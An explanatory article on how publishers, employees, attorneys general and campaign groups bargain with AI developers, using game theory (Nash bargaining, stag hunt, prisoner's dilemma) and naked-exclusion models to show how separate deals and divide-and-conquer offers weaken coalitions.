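# Early Settlers and Holdouts in Collective Bargaining with AI Developers

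## Who bargains with AI developers, and what a separate deal is

A consultant who spent over a decade at Google told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, appears to sign one news licence per country, usually with the largest publisher. OpenAI has signed none in Denmark, where almost the whole press bargains with it as one body.

Publishers, authors, employees, state officials and campaigners press AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train and sell large AI models. Some want money or legal rights. Others want a safety commitment, which is a developer's promise to limit, test, disclose or delay something in order to reduce harm from its systems. Parties that press the same developer for the same thing form a coalition, whether or not a contract binds them. The Danish publishers' organisation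 negotiates on its members' behalf. SPUR, a group founded by the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian and other British media, works on shared technical standards and a licensing framework, and leaves its members free to sell on their own.

A developer bargaining with a coalition can make a separate deal, which is an agreement with one or more members but not all of them. Whether this hurts or helps the members left out depends on what they can still threaten to do and on what each expects the others to do.

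### The parties and their threats

Rights holders, such as newspapers, authors and music publishers, can sue AI developers and refuse to license work to them. Bryant (2026), in *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement by News Publisher Coalition*, reported in June that a large group of American print and digital publishers had sued together. A suit can also lead to a commercial deal, which is how the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*.

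Refusing to license is a weaker threat when the developer already has the material. Karen Rønde, who runs the Danish organisation, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google do not dispute having trained on its members' articles but will not pay for them. A publisher can still withhold future reporting and permission to display it. OpenAI obtained both from the French daily Le Figaro in November 2026. *Le Figaro inngår KI-avtale med OpenAI* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) describes an agreement that lets ChatGPT present current coverage and archive pieces in summaries and extracts, with links to the originals.

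Employees can strike or leave. Staff at the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, want an end to military use of the company's AI by the United States and Israel, an independent ethics body and a personal right to refuse work on moral grounds. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that their campaign includes "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as the Gemini assistant. *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026) reports that the company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body. About 1,200 London employees will soon vote on union representation. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company disputes whether staff may bargain over contracts and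 technologies, as opposed to hours and holiday pay.

An employee can resign only once, but the resignation can draw wide attention. Jacob Coxon, a senior employee, left Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk that self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. Yglesias (2026) admits in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* that he thought little of the resignation until it became a national story. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, made her employment terms public when she left. Steinhorn reports that the company now wants to amend the clause that forbade staff to disparage it for life. Liguori's former colleagues stand to get most of the benefit, though she bore the consequences of going public.

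A US state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can object to a company's plans in court. OpenAI needed two of them not to do so when it restructured its for-profit arm in 2025. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, reviewed the plan for a year and then issued a "statement of no objection", on conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them. OpenAI's nonprofit parent keeps control. On safety questions, directors of the for-profit company may consider only its mission, not its stockholders' returns. A safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Rob Bonta of California, who worked with Jennings on the review and also won concessions, told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. In return for these commitments,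 the two officials did not oppose the plan, but OpenAI's rivals and critics gave up nothing and could still sue.

Campaign groups have no labour or articles to withhold, so they threaten to change the law. Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, wrote a California bill on chatbots and children, which the governor vetoed in 2025. It then proposed a ballot measure with similar provisions. OpenAI replied with a rival measure that largely copied existing law, and CalMatters (2026) reported that the two sides merged their proposals in January 2026. The joint text requires independent audits for risks to children and bans advertising aimed at them. It drops Common Sense's proposed bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. The measure needed 874,641 signatures to go before voters, so only a group with a lot of money or a lot of volunteers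 can make such a threat credible.

### Early settlers, remaining members, free riders and holdouts

Other child-safety advocates thought the merged measure was too weak, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. In bargaining terms, Common Sense is an early settler, a coalition member that makes a separate deal while the others are still pressing. Its critics are remaining members, who have not settled after someone else has. The coalition was loose, since no member had promised to stay in it.

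A free rider benefits from what the coalition wins without sharing the burden of pressing for it. If the DeepMind ballot succeeds, the union will negotiate for the whole London office, including people who never joined it or never voted. Unlike an early settler, a free rider makes no deal at all. It harms the coalition by adding nothing to the pressure.

"Holdout" is a more confusing word because people use it for two opposite kinds of bargainer. Suppose ten newspapers sue a developer together, and nine accept separate offers while the tenth continues the suit. Journalists will call the tenth the last holdout, probably with some admiration. Now suppose instead that the ten have negotiated a joint licence that takes effect only if all of them sign. Nine sign, and the tenth refuses because the deal now depends on its signature and it wants extra payment for signing. People call this newspaper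 a holdout as well.

An observer with only a list of signatures could not tell the loyal paper from the one seeking better terms, since one name out of ten is missing in both cases. The loyal paper maintains the joint threat, while the other uses the joint deal to raise its own price. A rule that lets nine members bind the tenth would stop the second paper from doing this, but it would also force the loyal paper to drop its case. From here on, "holdout" means only a party that stays out of a joint settlement or pool in the hope of better terms for itself, and the loyal paper is called a "remaining member".

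### What a party gets if the talks fail

A threat affects the price of a deal by changing a party's outside option, which is what that party gets if the talks end without agreement. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two rational bargainers will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. If each bargainer values an extra dollar the same however many they already have, they split the gain from agreement equally.

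Take a publisher and a developer who could create $12 million of value between them with a licence. Without one, the publisher would sue and expect to clear $2 million after legal costs. The developer would do without the archive, pay its lawyers and whatever the court ordered, and end up $4 million ahead. Agreement is therefore worth 12 − 2 − 4 = $6 million more than a breakdown. Each side takes half of that on top of its outside option, so the publisher ends with 2 + 3 = $5 million and the developer with 4 + 3 = $7 million. In general, with *V* for the total value, *p* for the publisher's outside option and *d* for the developer's:

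publisher's share = (*V* + *p* − *d*) / 2

Suppose a court now rules for another publisher in a similar case, which shifts expected damages by $2 million in this publisher's favor. The publisher's outside option rises to $4 million and the developer's falls to $2 million. The gain from agreement is still $6 million, but the publisher now gets $7 million and the developer $5 million, even though the archive is no better than before.

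Court rulings have moved these numbers in both directions. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German body that manages music rights collectively, over the use of song lyrics in ChatGPT (European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency, *German court rules in favour of music rights management organisation against OpenAI*, 2025). In July 2026 the Delhi High Court found that OpenAI had not infringed copyright by training on articles from ANI, an Indian news agency. That ruling concerned only a request for a temporary injunction (European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency, 2026). The case continues, so ANI's outside option has shrunk but not disappeared.

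The developer's outside option matters just as much, because even a nearly complete coalition can be weak if the developer can manage without the whole coalition. The Danish organisation represents 99% of the country's news industry, according to *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court* (Rønde, 2026). It said OpenAI had told it that "they would not prioritise Denmark" (Euronews, 2025).

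Reports on Google's staff disagree about how much leverage employees have. Nolan's sources said that layoffs and cost-cutting across the technology sector had eroded it. Steinhorn's said that DeepMind's researchers are too scarce to replace and that the laboratory has had no layoffs in years. Both may be right, since Nolan's sources were talking about the wider industry and Steinhorn's about DeepMind.

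Nash's split gives weight to threats that nobody wants to carry out. In later models, where the two sides trade offers over time, an outside option worth less than the expected deal does not affect the price, because everyone knows its owner will not use it. On that reasoning, the publisher and the developer above would ignore the lawsuit and take $6 million each if they were equally patient. This objection is much weaker when a suit is already running during the talks, as Folha's was, because both sides then face legal bills and the risk of a bad ruling until they agree.

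### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Nash's rule covers one party facing one developer. A member of a coalition must also guess what the other members will do. Two simple games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, describe this problem, and people often mistake one for the other. In *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the legal scholar McAdams (2008) counted more than 3,000 law journal articles that mentioned the prisoner's dilemma and 121 that mentioned the stag hunt, and argued that some of the 3,000 articles applied the wrong game.

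In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor offers two prisoners terms under which each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Here two publishers, A and B, take the prisoners' place. Each can hold (keep up the joint pressure) or settle (make a separate deal). The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are McAdams's prison terms with five added to every number, which leaves the game unchanged. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

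| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds | B settles |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A settles** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by holding and 5 by settling. If B settles, A gets 0 by holding and 2 by settling. A should settle in either case. B faces the same payoffs and settles too, so each gets 2 instead of the 4 they would have gotten if both had held.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. These are McAdams's own payoffs:

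| Stag hunt | B holds | B settles |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A settles** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here A does best by copying B. If B holds, A earns 4 by holding and 3 by settling. If B settles, A earns 0 by holding and 3 by settling. Both holding and both settling are therefore equilibria, outcomes in which neither player gains by changing course alone. Both players prefer the equilibrium in which they hold, but settling earns 3 for certain, while holding might earn nothing. If A thinks B will hold with probability *q*, holding earns A 4*q* on average, so A should hold only if *q* is above three quarters. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, A prefers to settle even when B is certain to hold.

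Larger coalitions work the same way, except that the threat may not need every member. Suppose ten publishers face the stag hunt payoffs, and their joint threat succeeds if at least seven of them hold. Each publisher then needs at least six of the other nine to hold. If it treats their choices as independent, it should hold only if it thinks each of them is at least about 71% likely to hold. If the threat needs nine of the ten, that figure rises to about 89%. A coalition that can lose a few members is therefore much easier to keep together than one that needs nearly all of them.

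What holds a coalition together depends on which game its members are in. In a stag hunt, members need reassurance that the others will stay, and public pledges or reliable news of who is still in can be enough. McAdams's example is the bank run, which some scholars had classified as a prisoner's dilemma. A depositor wants to queue for her money only if she expects the others to queue for theirs. Similarly, a rumour that one publisher has signed a separate deal can lead others to sign.

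In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help and may backfire, since a member who feels sure the others will hold can earn $5 million by settling alone. The members have to change the payoffs, for instance with a contract that fines anyone who settles. With the numbers above, a fine of $1.5 million would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. Settling alone would then earn $3.5 million, less than the $4 million from holding together, while settling alongside the other member would earn $0.5 million, more than the zero from holding alone. A fine of more than $2 million would make holding the better choice whatever the other member did.

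One way to tell the games apart is to ask whether a member would still settle if it knew everyone else would hold. An engineer who strikes alone risks her job for nothing, but she might gladly walk out with a thousand colleagues, so staff campaigns look more like stag hunts. Google's history loosely fits that reading. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, several resigned, and the company gave up the contract. In 2026 a little over 600 signed a letter against a new Pentagon deal, which was still in place when Nolan wrote. The smaller number of signers may not be the whole reason, given what Nolan's sources said about lost leverage.

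Publishers are harder to classify because which game they are in depends on what a lone settler can get. They are in a stag hunt if a lone settler gets 3 and in a prisoner's dilemma if it gets 5, and the developer decides which amount to offer.

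## When one party's deal lowers or raises what the others can get

The payoffs in those two games were assumptions. In a real negotiation, they depend on how one member's deal changes the others' positions. When a rival signs, the publisher's share in Nash's formula, (*V* + *p* − *d*) / 2, can change in two ways. The developer may find it easier or harder to manage without this publisher, which changes *V* − *d*. The publisher may also stand to get more or less by fighting on, which changes *p*.

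Economists call members of a coalition substitutes if a deal with one lowers *V* − *d* by making the developer need the others less, and complements if it raises *V* − *d* by making the developer need them more. Two newspapers that covered the same elections are probably substitutes. Two patents are complements if a product needs both.

### Three archives

Suppose three publishers each own an archive. A developer would gain $60 million from any one archive, $90 million from any two and $100 million from all three. The archives are substitutes, because the first adds $60 million, the second $30 million and the third only $10 million. Assume the publishers have no other use for their archives, so each has an outside option of zero. Assume also that the two sides of any deal split the gain from it equally.

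If the publishers bargain as one body, the developer must choose between all three archives and none, so they get half of the $100 million, or about $16.7 million each. If they bargain separately and everyone expects the other two deals to go through, an assumption economists call Nash-in-Nash, the developer loses only $10 million by going without one archive. Each publisher then gets $5 million, as if it were the last to sign, and the developer keeps $85 million. Ide (2024) uses this assumption in *Revisting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes* to study suppliers who negotiate with a single large retailer. Suppliers that merge can withdraw all their products at once, as the three publishers can when they bargain jointly.

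If the publishers instead sign in turn, each taking half of what its archive adds at that moment, they get $30 million, $15 million and $5 million. The total is the same $50 million as in the joint deal, but the first publisher takes most of it, so each publisher wants to sign first. A publisher that can get $30 million today is in a prisoner's dilemma, with a strong reason to leave a coalition that would earn it $16.7 million.

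The $30 million figure holds only if the developer ends up with nothing when its first talks fail. But a developer that looks ahead knows it could go to the other two publishers instead. After paying those two for their archives, the developer will have $85 million left if the first publisher signs and $52.5 million if it refuses for good. The first signature is therefore worth $32.5 million to the developer, and the publisher gets half of that.

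| How the publishers bargain ($ million) | First to sign | Second | Third | Total | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50 | 50 |
| Separately, each treated as the last to sign | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 85 |
| In turn, developer ignores later talks | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| In turn, developer looks ahead | 16.25 | 10 | 5 | 31.25 | 68.75 |

When the developer looks ahead, even the first publisher to sign does slightly worse than it would in the joint deal. All three publishers would rather stay together, but if the coalition is going to break up, each wants to leave first. This makes the situation much closer to a stag hunt. Leaving is still slightly tempting, because a publisher can get $17.5 million, a little more than in the joint deal, if the other two keep bargaining as a pair.

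These results reverse when the archives are complements. Suppose the archives are worth $100 million to the developer if all three publishers sign, and nothing otherwise. If each publisher is treated as the last to sign, each can claim $50 million. The claims total $150 million, more than the deal is worth, so the deal fails. If the publishers instead sign in turn, and the developer looks ahead and pays each of them on signing, they get $12.5 million, $25 million and $50 million in that order, so everyone wants to be last. Together they get $87.5 million, compared with $50 million from a joint deal. Publishers with complementary archives can therefore earn more by bargaining separately, provided that their demands don't make the deal fail. Patent owners often face this problem when a product needs all of their patents.

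### One union or two

Workers face the same choice when they decide whether to share a union. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, modelled a firm that bargains with two groups of workers, who first decide whether to organise together. The groups form one union if the firm can use either in place of the other, and two unions if it needs both. Goeddeke (2010), in *The influence of heterogenous bargaining strengths on optimal wage negotitations*, explains why. A firm can play substitutable groups off against each other unless they share a union. When the firm needs both groups, a strike by one also hurts the other, and a separate union ignores that damage when it decides how hard to bargain.

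According to *Multi-union Bargaining*, a firm that negotiates with two unions of substitutable workers, first with one and then with the other, employs too many members of the first union at the expense of the second.

German pilots, hospital doctors and train drivers fought for separate wage agreements after years of bargaining alongside larger unions. Their employers objected strongly, as the theory predicts for workers a firm cannot do without. Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, found that at least one group gains from having its own union even when the two kinds of workers can partly replace each other. They also found that the firm's profits fall when it faces two unions. But they assumed that the firm needs at least a few workers of each kind, so the groups are complements to some degree by assumption.

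Horn and Wolinsky's rule can fail when groups differ in bargaining strength. In Goeddeke's model, where one craft can be a much tougher bargainer than the other, complementary workers sometimes do better in one union and substitutable workers in two. Goeddeke also found that two unions get the same wages whether they merge or negotiate with the employer in the same round of talks. This result assumes that a merged union is exactly as strong as its two parts added together. If that assumption is roughly right, publishers that cannot agree on a common organisation could get most of its benefit by insisting on negotiating in the same round.

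### When a deal makes refusing worse

The three publishers had nothing to fall back on, so nobody else's deal could hurt their outside options. A publisher with a lawsuit does have something to lose. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, built a general model of this problem. One party, the principal, offers contracts to several others, the agents, and each agent's payoff depends on every agent's trade with the principal, including the trades of others. Segal has the agents paying the principal. With the payments turned round to fit a developer that buys, agent *i* gets

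*uᵢ*(*x*) + *wᵢ*

where *x* lists how much each agent trades and *wᵢ* is the payment to agent *i*. The principal gets *f*(*x*), its own benefit from all the trades, minus the payments. Agent *i* accepts only if its payoff is at least *uᵢ*(0, *x₋ᵢ*), which is what it would get by refusing while everyone else went ahead. The principal has no reason to pay more than that minimum, so its profit is

*f*(*x*) + Σ*uᵢ*(*x*) − Σ*uᵢ*(0, *x₋ᵢ*)

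The first two terms add up to the total value that everyone gets from the trades, and the last is the sum of what the agents would get by refusing. The principal can therefore raise its profit by increasing the total value or by making refusal worse. If an agent who refuses gets the same whatever the others do, only the total matters, so the principal chooses the trades that are best for the whole group. The principal tends to sign too many agents if each signature makes refusal worse for the rest, and too few if each signature makes it better.

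Suppose two publishers are suing a developer. The suit is worth $5 million to each if both continue, and $2 million to one that continues alone. The developer saves $4 million for each publisher that drops its claim. If both settle, the developer saves $8 million and the publishers give up $10 million, so the three parties together lose $2 million. Yet the developer can offer each publisher only slightly more than $2 million, because a publisher that refuses after the other has settled would get just $2 million. If both accept, the developer comes out almost $4 million ahead, and the publishers get about $4 million between them instead of $10 million.

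This works only if each publisher expects the other to accept. If each expects the other to refuse, $2 million is a poor offer and both will continue. Segal assumes that the agents reach the outcome the principal prefers, though a principal can design its offers to split the agents.

In one of Segal's examples, one party's deal instead raises what the others can get. When a creditor of a struggling company exchanges its debt for shares, the company becomes less likely to fail, and the remaining creditors' claims become safer. Each creditor would like the others to make the exchange while it keeps its own claim, so too few of them do.

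Segal proves these tendencies only for cases where the total value depends on how much the agents trade in all, not on which agents trade. He gives an example with two unequal agents in which the principal trades too much even though each trade makes refusing better for the other agent. Publishers differ widely in size, so the effect probably runs in the predicted direction for them, but this isn't certain.

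Later deals can also hurt early settlers. In another of Segal's examples, a manufacturer supplies two competing firms, and the three would together earn the most if each firm sold a quarter of a unit. Once the first firm has bought its quarter, the manufacturer and the second firm do better by selling three eighths of a unit through the second, which lowers the market price and cuts the first firm's revenue by a quarter. A newspaper that lets a chatbot display its articles could similarly lose readers when the developer signs the newspaper's main competitor.

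### When one person's data reveals another's

Personal data is an extreme case, because a person can lose from a sale she had no part in. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models an online platform that buys data to predict its users. If two users are alike, data from one helps the platform predict the other. A user who is about to lose most of her privacy through other people's sales will sell the rest cheaply.

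In their two-user example, take users who value their privacy exactly as highly as the platform values the information. If only one of them sells, the platform must pay her 0.50 in the model's units. If both sell, the price for each is

(2 − *ρ*²)² / (2(4 − *ρ*²))

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two users. At a correlation of zero, each still gets 0.50. At a correlation of 0.9, each gets about 0.22, so the platform pays less for both people's data than it would have paid for one person's. A user who refuses while the other sells loses about four fifths as much privacy as she would by being the only seller.

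The users' choice is also a stag hunt. With a correlation of 0.9 and any price between 0.22 and 0.50, it is an equilibrium for both users to sell and also for both to refuse. Acemoglu and colleagues, like Segal, assume the buyer gets the equilibrium it prefers. Under that assumption, the platform buys both users' data even if each values her privacy at up to 2.8 times what the information is worth to the platform. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem.

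Other people's data sales can also help a user who learns something useful from the shared data. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) shows that the effect depends on how people's data is related. If everyone has the same tastes and each person's data records them accurately, a consumer is worse off when the others share.

Proposals to fix such markets give intermediaries different roles. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest one that would process each person's data so that it no longer reveals anything about other people. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want trusted organisations to negotiate with AI companies for large groups of journalists, researchers and artists, because information costs almost nothing to copy and competition among sellers therefore pushes its price towards zero. They also ask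 governments to make clear that such joint bargaining does not break antitrust law. Joint bargaining suits substitutes, whose owners lose the most by selling separately.

### Precedent, information and lost support

The first deal can affect the remaining members even if the developer still needs their work as much as before, partly because it gives them a price to quote. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists a licence worth more than $250 million over five years between OpenAI and News Corp, owner of the *Wall Street Journal*; a deal of about $10 million between Microsoft and the academic publisher Taylor & Francis; and purchases of unpublished video at $1 to $4 a minute. The owner of another video library can easily quote the price per minute, but the News Corp figure is harder to use because it covers several newspapers and includes credits as well as cash.

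Remaining members gain from a high precedent and lose from a low one. Precedent also makes the developer bargain harder with early settlers. If fifty other publishers will demand the same terms, an extra $1 million for one publisher could cost the developer $51 million in total.

A deal also reveals information. *Data Market Platforms* (2020) points out that others can learn from a sale at a known price how much the firms involved value the data. Even if the price is secret, a settlement may mean that the developer feared the case, which would raise the remaining members' expectations, or that the publisher doubted it, which would lower them. The news can also break a coalition directly. In the stag hunt above, one unexpected settlement could lower a member's confidence that the other will hold from 80% to 70%, below the 75% it needs.

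Finally, a settler may stop paying for the joint effort. If ten publishers share a legal bill of $10 million, each pays $1 million. If three settle and stop contributing, the other seven pay about $1.4 million each. The coalition may also lose the settlers' documents, witnesses and publicity. Segal's model applies, for example, to the "yellow dog" contract, in which a worker promises an employer not to join a union. Each signature weakens the bargaining position of all the workers, including those who refused to sign. Lost support only hurts the remaining members, whereas precedent and information can also help them. A coalition can limit the damage by collecting money for the whole campaign at the start.

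### Substitutes for training, complements for legal peace

A group of publishers that sues a developer can sell it the use of their articles and an end to the lawsuits. The articles look like substitutes for one another, at least for training. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compares small language models trained on a large collection of web pages with and without the sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. Removing those sites cut the text by 8%, but the average score on ten tests of general knowledge barely changed (42.5 to 42.8). Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave a score of 42.6.

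One reason is that other sites republish the news. Before the filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with the *New York Times*, and afterwards 0.267% still did. The *Times* can block crawlers on its own site but cannot easily remove the copies elsewhere.

Medical publishers were harder to replace, and models trained without their blocked pages did noticeably worse on medical questions. These models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems. Some of the same researchers later filtered the training data for a full language model, *Apertus* (2025), in the same way, so a developer can build a model without the sites that refuse. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) predicts that bargaining will be weakest where the data is plentiful and easy to replace and each contribution is negligible.

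The tests did not measure the value of showing current news in a chatbot's answers. The former Google consultant's impression is that OpenAI signs one news licence per country, which suggests that a second newspaper adds little to those answers too.

Legal peace can have the opposite effect. If any one publisher could persuade a court to order a model's withdrawal, the developer would gain little from settling with the others until the last one had settled too. Suppose, in the three-archive example, that ending all three lawsuits is worth another $60 million to the developer, while ending only one or two is worth nothing. Deals with one, two and three publishers are then worth $60 million, $90 million and $160 million in total. The last deal adds $70 million, of which only $10 million comes from the archive. If each publisher is treated as the last to sign, each gets $35 million, or $105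 million in all, compared with $80 million from a joint deal.

Let *L* be what complete legal peace is worth to the developer, in millions of dollars. Three separate deals bring the publishers a total of 3(10 + *L*)/2, and a joint deal brings them (100 + *L*)/2. The publishers therefore earn more from a joint deal when *L* is below 35 and more from separate deals when *L* is between 35 and 170. When *L* is above 170, their separate claims add up to more than the developer would gain from all three deals, and the talks fail.

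This result depends on what a lone plaintiff can win. If each publisher could win damages only for its own articles, each settlement would remove only that publisher's share of the risk, and the lawsuits would be neither substitutes nor complements. If the developer could tolerate one lawsuit but not two, settling with the last publisher would add nothing to legal peace, and each publisher would again get $5 million.

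American hospitals offer a parallel. An insurer's customers may accept a plan that leaves out one important hospital but not a plan that leaves out two, so two hospitals that do not compete for patients can still be substitutes for the insurer. Ide cites two studies of mergers between hospitals in different markets, one finding that prices rose 17% and the other 7 to 9%, though better negotiators may explain part of those increases. Ide concludes that whether two products are substitutes or complements for consumers does not determine which they are for the intermediary that buys them, because the intermediary's profit depends on everything else it carries.

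A developer can also buy the archive licenses and the end of the lawsuits separately. In this example, licensing the archives one publisher at a time would cost $15 million, and a single settlement ending all the lawsuits would cost $30 million, half of $60 million. The total of $45 million is far below the $80 million that the publishers could get by bargaining jointly over both.

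## How a developer can buy off a coalition one member at a time

In the three-archive example, the developer saved money by dealing with the publishers separately, but it still paid each of them something. A developer that only wants to defeat a joint threat can sometimes do it by spending far less than the members lose, and in some cases almost nothing. It uses a tactic economists call divide and conquer, giving some members offers that make it unwise for the rest to hold out.

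### Five groups and one commitment

Suppose five campaign groups, A to E, want a developer to let outside experts test every new model before release. This commitment would cost the developer $35 million in fees and delays. Each group values it at $10 million, so any of them would give it up for a larger sum. The groups threaten to campaign for a law that the developer would like even less, and they can carry out the threat as long as at least four of them refuse to settle. The developer therefore has to settle with two groups to end the threat.

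A group that signs takes the developer's money, perhaps as a research grant, and leaves the campaign. It still benefits if the others win, because the outside testing they want would protect everyone.

Suppose the developer offers all five groups $100,000 at the same time. Whether a group should sign depends on how many of the others sign.

| Other groups that sign | Payoff from holding ($ million) | Payoff from signing ($ million) |
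|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10.1 |
| One | 10 | 0.1 |
| Two or more | 0 | 0.1 |

A group is pivotal when its choice decides whether the joint threat still works, which here happens only if exactly one other group signs. In every other case, it loses nothing by taking the money. If each group expects the rest to sign, all five sign, and the developer avoids a $35 million commitment for $500,000.

Tiny offers can also fail, because there is another stable outcome in which one group signs, the other four hold, and the developer has to make the commitment. But groups that cannot talk to each other will struggle to reach that outcome, since each would like to be the one that signs. A group with no idea what the others will do is also fairly cheap to tempt. If it thinks each of the other four is as likely to sign as to hold, the chance that exactly one of them signs is one in four. Holding is then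 worth $2.5 million to it, so it will sign for $3 million.

The developer can remove the doubt by offering just over $10 million each to A and B, and nothing to the others. A gets more than $10 million from the developer if it signs and at most $10 million if it holds out, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both sign. The developer spends about $20 million to save $35 million. A and B come out about even, while C, D and E lose $10 million each. Together, the developer and the groups are $15 million worse off than with the commitment.

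### Asking the groups in turn

Now suppose the developer approaches the groups one at a time, in alphabetical order, and everyone sees each answer. Each group gets one take-it-or-leave-it offer. We can work out what A will do by starting with E, the last group asked, and reasoning backward.

1. If one group has already signed when the developer reaches E, E is pivotal. The developer will pay E just over $10 million to avoid a $35 million commitment, and the threat fails.
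2. If one group has already signed when the developer reaches D, D knows that the developer will buy E's signature if D refuses. D loses the commitment either way, so it signs for a token sum.
3. If nobody has signed when the developer reaches D, D is pivotal, because E's signature alone could not break the threat. The developer will pay D just over $10 million and then pay E the same, since $20 million is still less than $35 million.
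4. If nobody has signed when the developer reaches C, C can see that refusing will not save the commitment, because the developer will then buy D and E. C signs for a token sum, and D, who is now in the position described in step 2, does too.
5. A and B reason in the same way as C. A signs for a token sum, then B does, and the threat is gone.

The developer never spends the $20 million, because it only needs the groups to know that it would. The groups lose a commitment worth $50 million to them so that the developer can save $35 million, and they get almost nothing in return, even though none of them has made a mistake.

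The tactic works even if the commitment isn't expensive. Suppose it would cost the developer only $12 million. The developer would no longer pay $20 million for D and E, so D could safely refuse if nobody had signed before it. That makes C pivotal, and the developer would pay C just over $10 million, knowing that D would then sign for a token sum. A and B can foresee this, so they still sign for almost nothing. The tactic stops working only when the commitment costs the developer less than $10 million, the price of a single pivotal group.

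A coalition is safer if its threat can survive more departures, but the added protection is small until that number is large. The table keeps the $35 million commitment and varies only the number of signatures needed to break the threat.

| Signatures needed | Certain success, all offers at once ($ million) | Offers in turn ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 20 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 30 | almost 0 |
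| 4 | 40, so not worth it | 10 |
| 5 | 50, so not worth it | 50, so not worth it |

If the developer needs four signatures, A can charge the full $10 million, because without A the developer would have to pay the four remaining groups a total of $40 million. Once A has signed, the others sign for token sums. Every group is pivotal only when a single holdout is enough to sustain the threat, and in that case the developer gives up on buying signatures and makes the commitment.

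### Exclusive contracts

Economists developed this argument to explain why customers might sign contracts that keep a monopolist's future rivals out of the market. "Chicago School" economists had argued that such contracts would be unprofitable, because customers gain more from competition than the seller gains from monopoly, so the seller could never afford to compensate them. In *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) replied that the seller may not have to. If there are 100 customers and a rival needs at least 15 to run efficiently, the monopolist can keep it out by signing 86. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too.

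They also worked through an example in which the seller asks the customers in turn. Monopoly is worth 10 per customer to the seller, competition is worth 14 to each customer, and the rival stays away once 90 of the 100 have signed. Paying 90 customers in full would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 that the monopoly would earn. But if the seller had already paid 70 of them, that money would be gone, and the seller would spend another 280 on the last 20 signatures to earn 300 from the 30 customers who were still free. The next ten customers can see this, so they sign for nothing, and the same reasoning then applies to the first 70.

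A customer who signs such a contract is stuck with the monopolist even if the rival arrives, so a customer who expects everyone else to refuse will turn down a small payment. A campaign group is easier to tempt because it still benefits from the outside testing if the others win it. If it expects the others to hold out, it will take the small payment.

Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected and extended the theory in 2000. *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2015) describes Segal and Whinston's result that the seller can fully compensate exactly as many customers as it needs and pay the others nothing, provided that the monopoly earns at least as much as this costs. The offers of just over $10 million to A and B follow the same plan. In a reply also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) welcomed the corrections and stressed that such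 contracts are normally too expensive to be worth buying. They are profitable only under limited conditions, one of which concerns the scale a firm needs to operate. The matching condition for a coalition is that its threat requires some minimum number of members.

Other economists have found the same tactic outside antitrust. *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2008) shows that a defendant can use it against people who sue separately.

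### Good offers first, worse offers later

For the five groups, refusing is worth either $10 million or nothing. In many other coalitions, each departure weakens the threat a little. If one of ten newspapers suing a developer drops out, the other nine can carry on with slightly less money and press attention.

Genicot and Ray's *Contracts and externalities* (2006) models agents whose outside options improve with the number of agents who have not yet signed. The principal still wins, even though the model rules out the miscoordination that would lead agents to accept tiny offers merely out of fear that the others will sign. According to their 2003 working paper, the principal begins by making good but unequal offers to several agents at once. It then approaches the rest one by one, with offers that are suddenly much lower and close to the worst outside option. The early offers have to be good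 because refusing is still worth a lot while most agents have not signed.

A generous first deal is therefore no sign that later ones will be generous. The precedent effect works in the opposite direction, since the remaining members can cite an early settler's terms. Precedent should matter most when those members can see the early terms and still have enough bargaining power to insist on them. If nobody can make the developer treat the members alike, it has good reason to give the first few good terms and the others bad ones.

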